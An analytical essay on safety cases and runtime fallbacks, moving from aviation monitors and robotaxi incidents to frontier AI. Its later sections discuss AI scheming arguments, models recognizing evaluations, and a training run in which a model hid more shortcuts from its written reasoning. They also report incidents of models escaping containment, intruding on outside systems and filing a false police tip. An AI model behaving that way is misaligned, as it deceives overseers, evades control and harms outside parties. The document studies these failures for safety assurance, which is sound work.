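ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turns this idea into requirements, mainly for unmanned aircraft. The designer identifies the limits the aircraft must not cross and sets a trigger threshold some way inside them. The unproven function flies the aircraft while it stays within the threshold. When the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a backup and a switch transfers control. If the backup brings the aircraft back inside the threshold, the monitor can return control to the unproven function. The backup keeps flying if it can only hold the aircraft between the threshold and the outer limit. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, the arrangement has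 failed.

The protection extends only to conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a backup can handle it. Designers have to identify both sets of conditions in advance and keep the aircraft where the two overlap. If there is a gap, Nagarajan and colleagues say designers can either develop a new monitor or backup for those conditions or forbid flight in them. They also require the monitor, switch and backup to meet the same level of assurance that the function they replace would have needed, even if the backup performs worse than that function.

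The unproven function can be a person instead of software. On some F-16 fighters, a system takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it away and then returns control to the pilot. In another of the standard's examples, the human pilot is the second backup for a machine-learning autopilot.

The AI company's monitor already works in much this way on single outputs. The AI system is the unproven function, and blocking the output is the backup. But the monitor is a learned component with a known miss rate, and it often can't detect the new kind of harmful output. Under the aviation standard, the company would have to build another monitor for these outputs or refuse the tasks that produce them.

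### Switching early enough

A backup can prevent a failure only if it takes over while recovery is still possible. Suppose a delivery vehicle travels at 10 metres a second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and needs half a second to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes. It covers 5 metres during the delay and 10 while braking, so the monitor has to trigger at least 15 metres from the obstacle. ASTM requires designers to count every such delay, from the sensor's input to the end of the recovery.

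Those 15 metres depend on a dry road. If rain halves the braking force, the vehicle needs 25 metres. With the trigger still set at 15, it hits the obstacle at about 7 metres a second, even though the monitor, the switch and the brakes have all worked as designed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the general point that a switching rule can be only as good as the engineers' description of the states from which the backup can still recover. Damage can change those states too. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha observe that a physical failure can alter how a system moves, so a backup designed for the intact system may no longer work.

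The statistical alarm from the previous section cannot meet this condition because it responds to misses that have already happened, whereas a vehicle's monitor can detect an obstacle before the collision. A fallback that starts with the alarm can limit further harm, but the safety case has to include the harm that came before the alarm.

### How much a system has to withhold

Abstention looks like the mildest fallback, since the system goes on answering most requests. Kotte shows that there is a minimum amount of it, which depends on how bad the system has become. Let *m* be the average loss over all answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *a* be the target for the answers that the system releases. Suppose it releases a share *p*. If it meets the target, released answers contribute at most *ap* to the overall average. Withheld answers contribute at most 1 − *p*, because no answer can have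 a loss above 1. So

*m* ≤ *ap* + (1 − *p*),

and rearranging gives

share withheld ≥ (*m* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

In Kotte's example, a language model with 72 billion parameters extracts names from news stories with an average loss of 0.24. To meet a target of 0.10, it has to withhold at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of its answers. If each answer is either right or wrong, a loss of 0.24 means that 240 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Withholding 156 of the wrong ones leaves 84 wrong among 844, which is just under 10%. Withholding only 140, the difference between the current loss and the target, would leave 100 wrong among 860, or 11.6%.

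Only a better model or a looser target can lower this minimum withholding rate, so more calibration data or a stronger theorem won't help. Reaching the minimum also requires a perfect confidence score, so that the system withholds only its worst answers. If the score is useless, the released answers are as bad as the rest, and the system can meet the target only by releasing nothing. Real scores fall between these extremes. A 14-billion-parameter model answered 34% of trivia questions wrongly, so a 15% error target required it to withhold at least 22% of its answers. With the best available score, it withheld 35%.

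After the break, the monitor passes 6.9 harmful outputs a day, so returning to two a day means stopping another 4.9. If the company knew exactly which outputs were harmful, it could do that by blocking about five more a day. If the scores gave no clue to which released outputs were harmful, it would have to block 71% of all released outputs at random. That is about 14,000 a day if one output in every 100 is harmful, as assumed earlier. A plan to lower the threshold is therefore incomplete until someone has checked how the new harmful outputs score.

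### Sixteen moves to new data

Kotte's transfer tests show that a system can miss its error target when it ignores the floor on how many answers it must withhold. Fixed thresholds missed a 10% target on 14 of 16 moves to new data, and the two that met it released almost nothing. The moves took models from news stories to social media or Wikipedia, and from trivia to questions typed into Google. Error rates on the new data were 40% or more, so every model had to withhold at least a third of its answers to meet the target.

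Kotte also tried a version of adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold after each result. It also missed the target in 14 of 16 runs with each of seven step sizes. This is weaker evidence against adaptation than it appears, because the update rule, as printed, lowers the threshold after errors. Kotte's system releases answers that score above the threshold, so lowering it releases more answers. The results fit the rule as printed, since the method withheld 10% or less in eight of the 16 runs, although the floor for those runs was nearly 40% or higher.

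Reversing the sign would help, but it would not restore the target. The method limits errors per question received, and a withheld answer doesn't count as an error. If a system withholds 80% of its answers, half of the answers it releases can be wrong even when the overall error rate is 10%. A safety case that promises "at most 10% errors" should specify whether that rate is per question received or per answer released.

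A third method did not exceed the target error rate on any of the 16 transfers. It tracks the results of all answers, including withheld ones, and releases answers only at thresholds where a running upper bound on the error rate is below the target. This result is limited evidence that the method is useful, because a system that released no answers would also never exceed the target. Kotte reports that the method released between 65% and 97% of answers on easier data, where the target was achievable, but those figures do not apply to the 16 transfers.

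### When only released answers get checked

The third method requires someone to check the answers that were never released to users. Kotte argues, with a short proof, that this is unavoidable. Suppose a system learns the outcome only of answers it releases, and promises that, with high probability, the error rate among them will never exceed 10%. It has to decide whether to release each answer before knowing whether that answer is right. Unless the system never releases anything, an adversary can wait for the first release and make that answer wrong, which puts the error rate at 100% and breaks the promise.

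The proof is correct, and checking the withheld answers would not defeat the adversary, who could still make the first released answer wrong. The proof rules out any promise about the observed error rate that holds from the first answer under every possible change. The third method's guarantee covers a different quantity, the average expected error over all answers above a threshold, including those it withheld. If the method checks 1,000 correct answers before releasing any, and the model then starts to get everything wrong, the method could release a run of wrong answers while that average stays low.

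Checking withheld answers also lets a company find out whether it can end a fallback. A company that has blocked a type of task can keep generating outputs for it, show them only to its reviewers, and lift the block when the results are good enough. If it checks only what it releases, it has to expose users to those outputs to find out whether they are good enough. A complete shutdown is worse in this respect, because users stop sending requests and there is nothing left to check.

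### Releasing only after evidence

Khosravi's method, Conformal Selective Acting, starts by abstaining. Its main example is a hospital whose own language model answers clinical questions and is updated weekly. An automatic checker looks for errors in dosage, contraindications and citations, and the hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail. For each of 15 confidence thresholds, an imaginary gambler bets that the answers that pass it meet the limit. The gambler's wealth grows with each correct answer and falls with each error. The system uses the most permissive threshold at which the gambler has won enough. If there is none, it releases nothing.

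This reverses the burden of proof in the earlier alarm, where the system kept running until the gambler won. With a 10% target and a 5% chance of wrongly approving a threshold, the published betting rule requires about 500 correct answers in a row before the first release.

The guarantee holds only if less confident answers fail at least as often as more confident ones, updates happen only between rounds, and the model's behavior drifts by no more than a set allowance. It covers only the errors the checker can find. It is of little use where the checker finishes before the answer goes out, since the hospital could then withhold each answer that fails.

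The method never exceeded its target in 480 test streams from eight sets of medical, legal, financial, mathematical and science questions. At the targets Khosravi reports in detail, it released between 29% and 72% of answers. Khosravi then put the questions into 16 deliberately difficult orders and ran each order ten times. The method again never exceeded its target, but for nine of the orders it released no answers in any run. The abstract's description of the method as "non-refusing" in every test is therefore wrong. The average error rate of 3.2% for these tests counts those nine orders as zero, and the average over the other seven was about 7.3%.

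Refusing everything may well have been the right response to those orders, but it would have left the hospital's doctors without an assistant. A safety case that relies on this method has to include a plan for that.

### Counting the misses before the alarm

In the ten days between the break and the alarm, the monitor passes 69 harmful outputs instead of 20, so about 49 extra people or firms receive something harmful before the fallback begins.

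A larger break does not necessarily do more harm, because the alarm goes off sooner. The delays below are the ones given earlier, which assume 25 audited harmful outputs a day and the best possible bet.

| New miss rate | Extra misses a day | Days to the alarm | Extra misses before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1 | 168 | About 168 |
| 3.45% | 4.9 | 10 | About 49 |
| 6% | 10 | 3.2 | About 32 |
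| 40% | 78 | 0.16 | About 12 |

The slight deterioration does the most damage, because it lasts nearly half a year. These figures are also favourable. If the betting had already run through 100 quiet days and the alarm took 77 days instead of ten, the 3.45% break would cause about 377 extra misses.

The fallback has a miss rate too, and it can last a long time. To recalibrate the monitor on 999 new harmful outputs, staff who find 25 a day need 40 days. Suppose that extra blocking and human review hold misses to three a day in the meantime. If one such break occurs in a year, the expected total is

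(315 × 2) + (10 × 6.9) + (40 × 3) = 819.

The original claim of 1% implies 730 cases of harm. Without any alarm, a break on day 200 would bring the total to about 1,540. The alarm and fallback prevent most of that increase, but the total still exceeds 730 by 89 cases, so a company that promises 730 has understated the harm. An honest promise has to cover the harm before the break, between the break and the alarm, and during the fallback. It also has to estimate how often breaks occur, for which the company may have little evidence in its first year.

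However, if a single miss could cause a catastrophe, a fallback that starts after 69 misses offers no protection, so the safety case needs a barrier that works before the first miss.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

Fallbacks also rest on assumptions and can fail badly, as an accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 showed. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs it from reports that the robotaxi company Cruise commissioned from a law firm and an engineering consultancy. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour and stopped in under two seconds, with her underneath it. About a twentieth of a second later, it began its fallback maneuver of pulling over and dragged her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

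The car's fallback was to pull over. The industry calls the goal of such a fallback a "minimal risk condition", though Koopman points out that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it. According to the consultancy's findings, which Cruise published, the car had classified the collision as a side impact and would otherwise have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. An error in its map contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere to pull over to.

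The consultants identified no hardware or software failure. The fallback assumed that the car could identify what it had hit, but the collision made that difficult because the car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving and they could not help in time. A different fallback limited the harm. A wheel was slipping against the pedestrian's legs, and the software stopped the car in response to the slip. Otherwise, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

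Koopman concludes that the car should have needed approval from the remote center before it moved again. Cruise recalled the software, which affected 950 vehicles according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

Cruise also handled the disclosure badly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. In those meetings, its representatives played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event but did not mention the dragging aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly in three of the meetings. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. Withdrawing a safety claim is a fallback that people have to carry out, so the plan for it should name who tells the regulator and require them to do so in plain words.

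### Cars that stopped in a blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they handled 7,000 of them successfully, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But a car occasionally asks remote staff to confirm that it is making the safest choice. The blackout caused a surge of these requests, and the staff fell behind. Some cars waited where they were, and AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes some that stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them. Waymo suspended its service and, as Smart Cities Dive reports, told the fleet to pull over and park.

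Handing a decision to a person works while few cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for confirmation once every ten hours. That makes 100 requests an hour, which is easy for a staff that can answer 600. If a blackout makes every car ask once every ten minutes, 6,000 requests arrive each hour and the queue grows by 5,400 an hour, a problem that testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal.

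The monitor's company could create a similar queue. It handles about 20,000 outputs a day, and its auditors already read 2,500 of them. A fallback that sends 10% of outputs to human review adds another 2,000. If the company moves auditors to this review, the alarm loses its data just when staff need to know whether the fallback is working.

### Failures with a common cause

A fallback is of little use if the event that breaks the main system also disables it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests for remote help, but the blackout had both increased the cars' need for that help and damaged a network that could be used to provide it.

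Identical copies offer no protection against a design fault, because they all contain it. *GURU* (2026) notes that operating experience in nuclear plants points to software faults shared by every copy as the main concern of this kind, and that the established defense is a backup with a different design. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicated learned components also tend to share errors, and recommends using different algorithms or sensor types.

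A second monitor trained on the same labeled outputs will probably miss the same new kind of harm. Limiting the system to a list of approved replies would avoid this problem, since it does not depend on recognizing harm. It would also make the system much less useful to customers, which is the usual drawback of a backup that fails for different reasons than the original safeguard.

### Where stopping is unsafe

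Neither moving nor staying still is safe everywhere. Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still, and some of Waymo's did the opposite. Axios raises the possibility that hundreds of motionless robotaxis could block the emergency services during an earthquake or fire. An aircraft can't stay still in mid-flight, so its backup has to be able to fly. One German design for unmanned cargo aircraft does deliberately end the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. That is acceptable only because the permitted area is unpopulated, so the fallback depends on the map of where people live.

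Software that acts for its users can have the same problem. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave some of them in neither place. A suitable fallback would block new tasks immediately but finish or reverse those already under way. This works only if the agent is still reliable enough to finish them or a simpler program can undo its work.

### The cost of false alarms

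When a fallback is very disruptive, so are false alarms, and staff who have sat through several will be tempted to switch the alarm off. Under the simple rule of suspending the claim after seven misses in a day, a monitor that is working properly would trigger the fallback about once every 230 days. If each fallback lasts 40 days, the company would spend roughly 15% of its time in fallback unnecessarily. The betting alarm has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, so it avoids most of this disruption, but it takes longer to respond.

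ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching between the main system and the backup. For the monitor, that means requiring more than the absence of an alarm before ending the fallback. One possible requirement is that the monitor miss none of 299 audited harmful outputs. That result would support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and the outputs would take 12 days to collect.

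The company can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. For example, it could audit 100 harmful outputs a day instead of 25 once the gambler's wealth reaches 10, and start blocking outputs only when it reaches 100. If the miss rate rises to 3.45%, the wealth reaches 10 in about five days and 100 little more than a day later. The extra misses fall from 49 to about 30. The chance of ever starting the additional audits without cause is at most 10%, and if that happens, staff read half of all traffic for a few days.

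## Assumptions in safety cases for frontier AI models

Staff can check whether a monitor still works by reading what it let through. But frontier AI developers often have to argue about events nobody has yet observed, such as a model secretly working against the company that built it. Such an argument depends partly on what the model would do if it believed nobody was checking, and developers cannot establish that from supervised behavior, however large the sample.

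### An argument from inability

Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) describes scheming as AI systems hiding their true capabilities and objectives while covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming. This approach avoids the harder task of proving that the model's goals are good.

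```
PREMISE 1    To cause severe harm by scheming, the model needs
             both stealth and situational awareness.
PREMISE 2    The model lacks at least one of them.
CONCLUSION   The model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.
```

Stealth here means evading oversight as effectively as the most skilled humans could. Situational awareness means that a model knows enough about itself and its surroundings, such as whether it is being tested, to act on that knowledge. The argument is logically valid. DeepMind supports the first premise with published research and an analysis of possible threats, and the second with tests on tasks that stand in for real ones.

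The second premise requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, which gives a margin of safety if the test errors are independent. If each test result is 95% likely to be right, the chance that at least one is right is then 99.75%. But both results assume that the model did its best. If there is a 5% chance that it hid its abilities, both could be wrong together, and the tests would support little more than 95% confidence.

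### What outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review in which six reviewers worked on the case for about a day a week over three months, with little contact with DeepMind. Using Assurance 2.0, the logic-first method described earlier, they listed ways the model could cause severe harm, looked for defeaters and wrote arguments for the opposite conclusion. They praised the case as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing frontier models.

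The reviewers also found that the safety case's top claim was broader than its argument. The claim was about severe harm in general, but the argument seemed to cover only harm from a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from its developer's intentions. It was unclear whether the claim included harm from a person misusing a scheming model or from an ordinary mistake. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

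The scope was vague in other ways. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not specify whether "the model" included the tools, memory and surrounding software that let a language model act. Some of these gaps would matter less if the case were only a research exercise, but the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to release the model.

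The first premise had a more serious weakness. It relied on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

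Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike failure qualifies, but one counterexample is enough. Nobody at CrowdStrike was hiding anything, and a saboteur with the same access would only have to make the damaging change look like a mistake. If access matters more than stealth, low scores on stealth tests are weak evidence about the risk.

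### A claim that its author is working to make false

The safety case had no justified period of validity. According to Barrett and colleagues, the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes alert levels set below the capability levels that DeepMind considers critical. If a model stays below an alert level, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. Whether that assumption holds depends on how fast capabilities grow between tests.

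Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make an AI assistant more useful, so DeepMind's product work tends to strengthen them and undermine its own safety case. The reviewers therefore called for a sub-argument specifying what observed behavior would invalidate the case. For example, the claim could lapse if a new version passes one of the stealth tests, if the model gains long-term memory, or if staff catch it concealing an action in ordinary use. The first two conditions are easy to check, but the third depends on staff noticing a concealed action.

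An earlier model can also weaken the safety case for a later one. The reviewers describe "precursor pathways", in which a model damages the developer's safety systems or staff come to rely on it too much, and its successor exploits the resulting weakness. A developer could test the successor perfectly and still be wrong about the oversight around it. A list of invalidating conditions should therefore include changes to the safety systems as well as to the model.

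### Tests that a model may recognize

The limitations section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists three problems with evidence of this kind. A model may be able to tell a test from real use (evaluation awareness). A larger model may gain an ability that trends in smaller models did not predict (sudden change with scale). A model may also have abilities that the tests did not bring out (hidden capabilities).

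A short calculation shows how much damage evaluation awareness can do. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in a share *r* of real tasks. It recognizes a share *d* of tests and always behaves well in those, and in the remaining tests it behaves as it would in real use. Evaluators will then see harmful behavior in *r*(1 − *d*) of tests. If they run 1,000 independent tests and see none, they can be 95% confident that *r*(1 − *d*) is below 0.3%, which means that

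*r* ≤ 0.3% / (1 − *d*).

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Limit on harmful behavior in real use |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 99.8% | No limit |

For any fixed *d* below 100%, more tests lower the limit. But evaluators don't know *d* and can't learn it from the tests, because a test that the model silently recognized looks the same as one in which it behaved well for better reasons. The limit is therefore another guarantee that depends on an assumption, and that assumption becomes less plausible as models become more capable.

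Developers can try to avoid the problem in two ways, but each remedy assumes that another limitation is small. They can study earlier models that were too weak to recognize a test and extrapolate the trend. This works only if abilities grow smoothly, so the second of Anthropic's limitations applies to it. They can also use special training or prompts to draw out everything the model can do, but failing to draw out an ability does not prove that the model lacks it.

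More realistic tests help somewhat. OpenAI replays records of its employees' real programming work before it lets them use a new model outside a sealed environment, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A replay should be harder for a model to recognize as a test than an artificial puzzle, but the model may still notice that the dates are old or that nobody reacts to its changes.

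### When written reasoning stops being evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model suspects a test or intends to cheat. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI assesses how easy each model is to monitor, and considers it easier if the model writes down an intention to cheat. A safety argument that relies on this monitoring assumes that a model that cheats will usually mention it in its reasoning.

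Google described a failure of this assumption in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone who counted only those. But the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention, which somebody relying on the written reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

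Developers can detect the failure only by comparing what the model wrote with what it did. They can do this for shortcuts in training because they can inspect the finished work. It is much harder when the model suspects it is being tested, because that suspicion may leave no trace except in the reasoning.

Google already had a rule to avoid penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, and it cited this run as an example of why. The accident shows that developers also need to check whether the rule is being followed. "No training penalty acts on the model's reasoning" is a good assumption for a safety case because engineers can verify it in the training code, whereas nobody can directly verify that a model's reasoning is honest. If it turns out false, the fallback could be to treat the reasoning of any affected model as unreliable and retrain from an earlier version.

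### Simplifications that are true enough

Every safety case must contain some false statements. For example, engineers treat every miss as equally harmful, or assume that exactly 200 harmful outputs arrive each day. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026, proposes searching for these simplifications, asking whether each is true enough for the decision at hand, and sorting them into harmless falsehoods, useful assumptions and defeaters. It takes the idea that a simplification can be true enough from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls a useful idealization a "felicitous falsehood".

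The monitor's figure of 200 outputs a day is a harmless falsehood, because no decision in the safety case would change if the real number were 180 or 230. The claim that the AI system stays at version 7.2 is a useful assumption. It makes the argument possible, but someone has to check it because it could become false in a way that matters. DeepMind's premise about human oversight turned out to be a defeater when the reviewers found a counterexample, because the argument needs the premise and it is false as stated.

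A simplification can change category when the decision changes. Ignoring a tiny new source of harmful outputs is harmless if the safety case promises a miss rate of 1% but, as shown earlier, not if it promises one in a million. Whoever sorts the simplifications therefore has to start from the decision and the size of the risk, and sort them again whenever the company uses an old argument for a new purpose.

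For example, RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker described earlier, treated DeepMind's case as a possible component of its draft safety case for a coding agent, and later withdrew an inherited premise about oversight. The draft also relies on taking the agent out of service if something goes wrong. The paper raises three timing problems: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's abilities while the claim is in force, and code already shipped in robots, which will keep running it after the agent is switched off.

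In the trial, the researchers found simplifications of this sort at every level of uncertainty, from engineering measurements to the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They considered the search one of the most valuable additions to current practice. The evidence is thin, since they played the roles themselves and did not test whether a decision-maker understood the result. But the search doesn't require probability estimates, which makes it more practical than many of the methods in the debate over quantified doubt.

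### Writing down when a case lapses

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) turns part of the reviewers' request into a formal commitment. Under Measure 7.2, companies that sign the code must explain in a report on each model why they consider its systemic risks acceptable. They must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The DeepMind case would have needed such a list, and evaluation awareness is foreseeable. This requirement cannot cover conditions that nobody has foreseen.

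In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' general safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not specified how capable a model would have to become before they paused its development.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in September 2026, at least as a proposal. It holds that companies should complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The proposal applies safety cases to training as well as release, as Feakins and colleagues had wanted. The paper calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear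 power will be hard, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes documentation that covers how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run.

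The guidelines also include the trigger that DeepMind's case lacked. If anyone finds a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company must begin a prepared plan to pause every affected run. The word "might" allows an undercutting defeater to stop the work before anyone has shown that harm occurred. Whether this happens in practice depends on who decides whether a problem is serious enough, and a dissenting colleague is less independent than the outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's case. 卜 reports that auditors should have enough access to check whether the case is valid, which would help.

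### Tests that reached the outside world

It is easier to tell when a model's containment failed than when its honesty did, because actions on other people's computers leave a record. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. This contradicted the assumption that nothing a model did in a test would affect anyone outside it. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

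In one case in July, a model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, but later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Suspending internet access is a sound fallback because it removes the route to harm without requiring anyone to predict what the model will do, but the suspension came about three months after the false tip. To limit the damage, a fallback would have needed to check outgoing actions while the evaluation was running.

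OpenAI had a more serious failure the same month. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models escaped an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and staff began treating this as a security incident the next day.

Two assumptions had failed, one about containment and one about which activities were riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs because it considered those the riskiest. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The July incident began in an evaluation, which was outside both priority groups. A developer that monitors only where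 it expects trouble cannot use the resulting data to check whether trouble arises elsewhere.

After the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research systems if they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. It then expanded its monitoring of training and evaluation with tools, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used. A safety case that promises to check its assumptions this way has to set aside substantial computing power for it.

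The new monitoring came with a written fallback. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The procedure rightly makes a pause the default when doubt remains.

### An automatic shutdown that failed

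A month later, on September 20, the fallback was needed when an OpenAI research model in a restricted training environment contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

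Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades made after July were insufficient. OpenAI had assumed that the stronger containment would hold and that an alert would lead to a prompt stop, and both assumptions failed in the same incident. Detection worked well, but the response was delayed by about five times the 30 minutes in the August rule, almost entirely after a person knew about the problem.

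OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and added barriers in two separate layers. TechSpot reports that the company would not resume training the model involved and planned to start a new run instead. This is more cautious than repairing the environment and continuing the same run, because the model may have learned something from the episode that later tests would not reveal.

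The September 28 guidelines include an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. As 卜 describes it, that rule would not have stopped the September run, because someone acknowledged the alert after three minutes. Acknowledging an alert shows only that someone has seen it. The August rule suits this failure better because it requires a pause unless staff can rule out a real problem, but it also needs a working shutdown.

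OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that now connects all research work that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. If Control Room itself fails, the output also stops. 日本時事新聞 adds that researchers do not have to build a stopping mechanism into their own programs, so one badly written program cannot disable it. These features directly address the broken link in September's chain.

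The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to intervene. With the September alert times, the run would have stopped after almost 19 minutes if someone had made that decision as soon as they saw the alert. If the staff had used the full 30 minutes allowed in August, it would have stopped after about 46 minutes. A safety case that promises a stop in 35 seconds should therefore also state the time allowed for detection and the decision.

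Even short delays matter when many agents work at once. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A group that size does 97 hours of combined work in 35 seconds and about 3,000 hours in 18 minutes. Where a single action could be catastrophic, the safety argument would have to rest on containment instead.

Developers can at least learn from each other's failures. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published four days before the September incident, came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. If another company has written down its own assumptions, it could use such reports to check which of them would have failed, and so find defeaters with little effort.

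### A different main assumption at each stage

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company's safeguards change between training, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because, as 日本時事新聞 reports, it thinks that training a model to behave well cannot yet prevent harm on its own. When employees start using the model for ordinary work, the model gains access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, and the safety argument relies more on its good behavior and on automatic filters.

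A safety case for the first stage therefore cannot carry over unchanged to the second. Moving a model out of containment removes one of the case's main supports and makes the case depend more on an assumption the company had considered too weak to rely on alone. OpenAI sensibly requires additional tests of behavior before this step and continues to monitor every run. But the monitoring partly depends on honest written reasoning, so both safeguards could fail together if a model recognized the tests and stopped writing down its intentions.

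Different stages also need different fallbacks. A company can stop a training run without disrupting customers. After public release, shutting the model down may interrupt thousands of businesses, so managers will be more reluctant to act on an uncertain alert. The best time to act on a doubtful assumption is usually before the next stage, when stopping is less disruptive.

### Whether safety cases are premature

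*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against letting safety cases control the speed of AI development. Under this scheme, a company halts development if it cannot convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy. Westover's central objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgments under strong pressure to let work continue, and they could officially approve a weak argument.

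This objection has force because a developer can use the inability argument only while a model is too weak to do severe harm. After that, the developer has to argue that containment will hold, that monitoring will catch misbehavior, or that the model will not misbehave. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a reason not to be very confident in containment, the Gemini run exposed a weakness in monitoring, and a model may recognize when its behavior is being tested. These arguments can still support each other, but nobody has shown that they fail independently.

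Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, raises a related difficulty. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and treating everything else as its environment. If the boundary is too tight, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for things they cannot control. Long thinks that applying such methods to advanced AI immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems studied in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals. Drawing the boundary is one place where these problems arise. Before July, an outside company's computers would have seemed clearly part of the environment.

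In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that safety cases can help show decision-makers whether a system is safe, while research continues on how to write them. Buhl and colleagues also discuss what still has to happen before the method is ready. The DeepMind review is good evidence for starting early. Six outsiders working part-time found a false premise and several gaps in the scope in about four person-months. They could not have done this if DeepMind had published only a statement that the model had passed its tests, without its reasoning.

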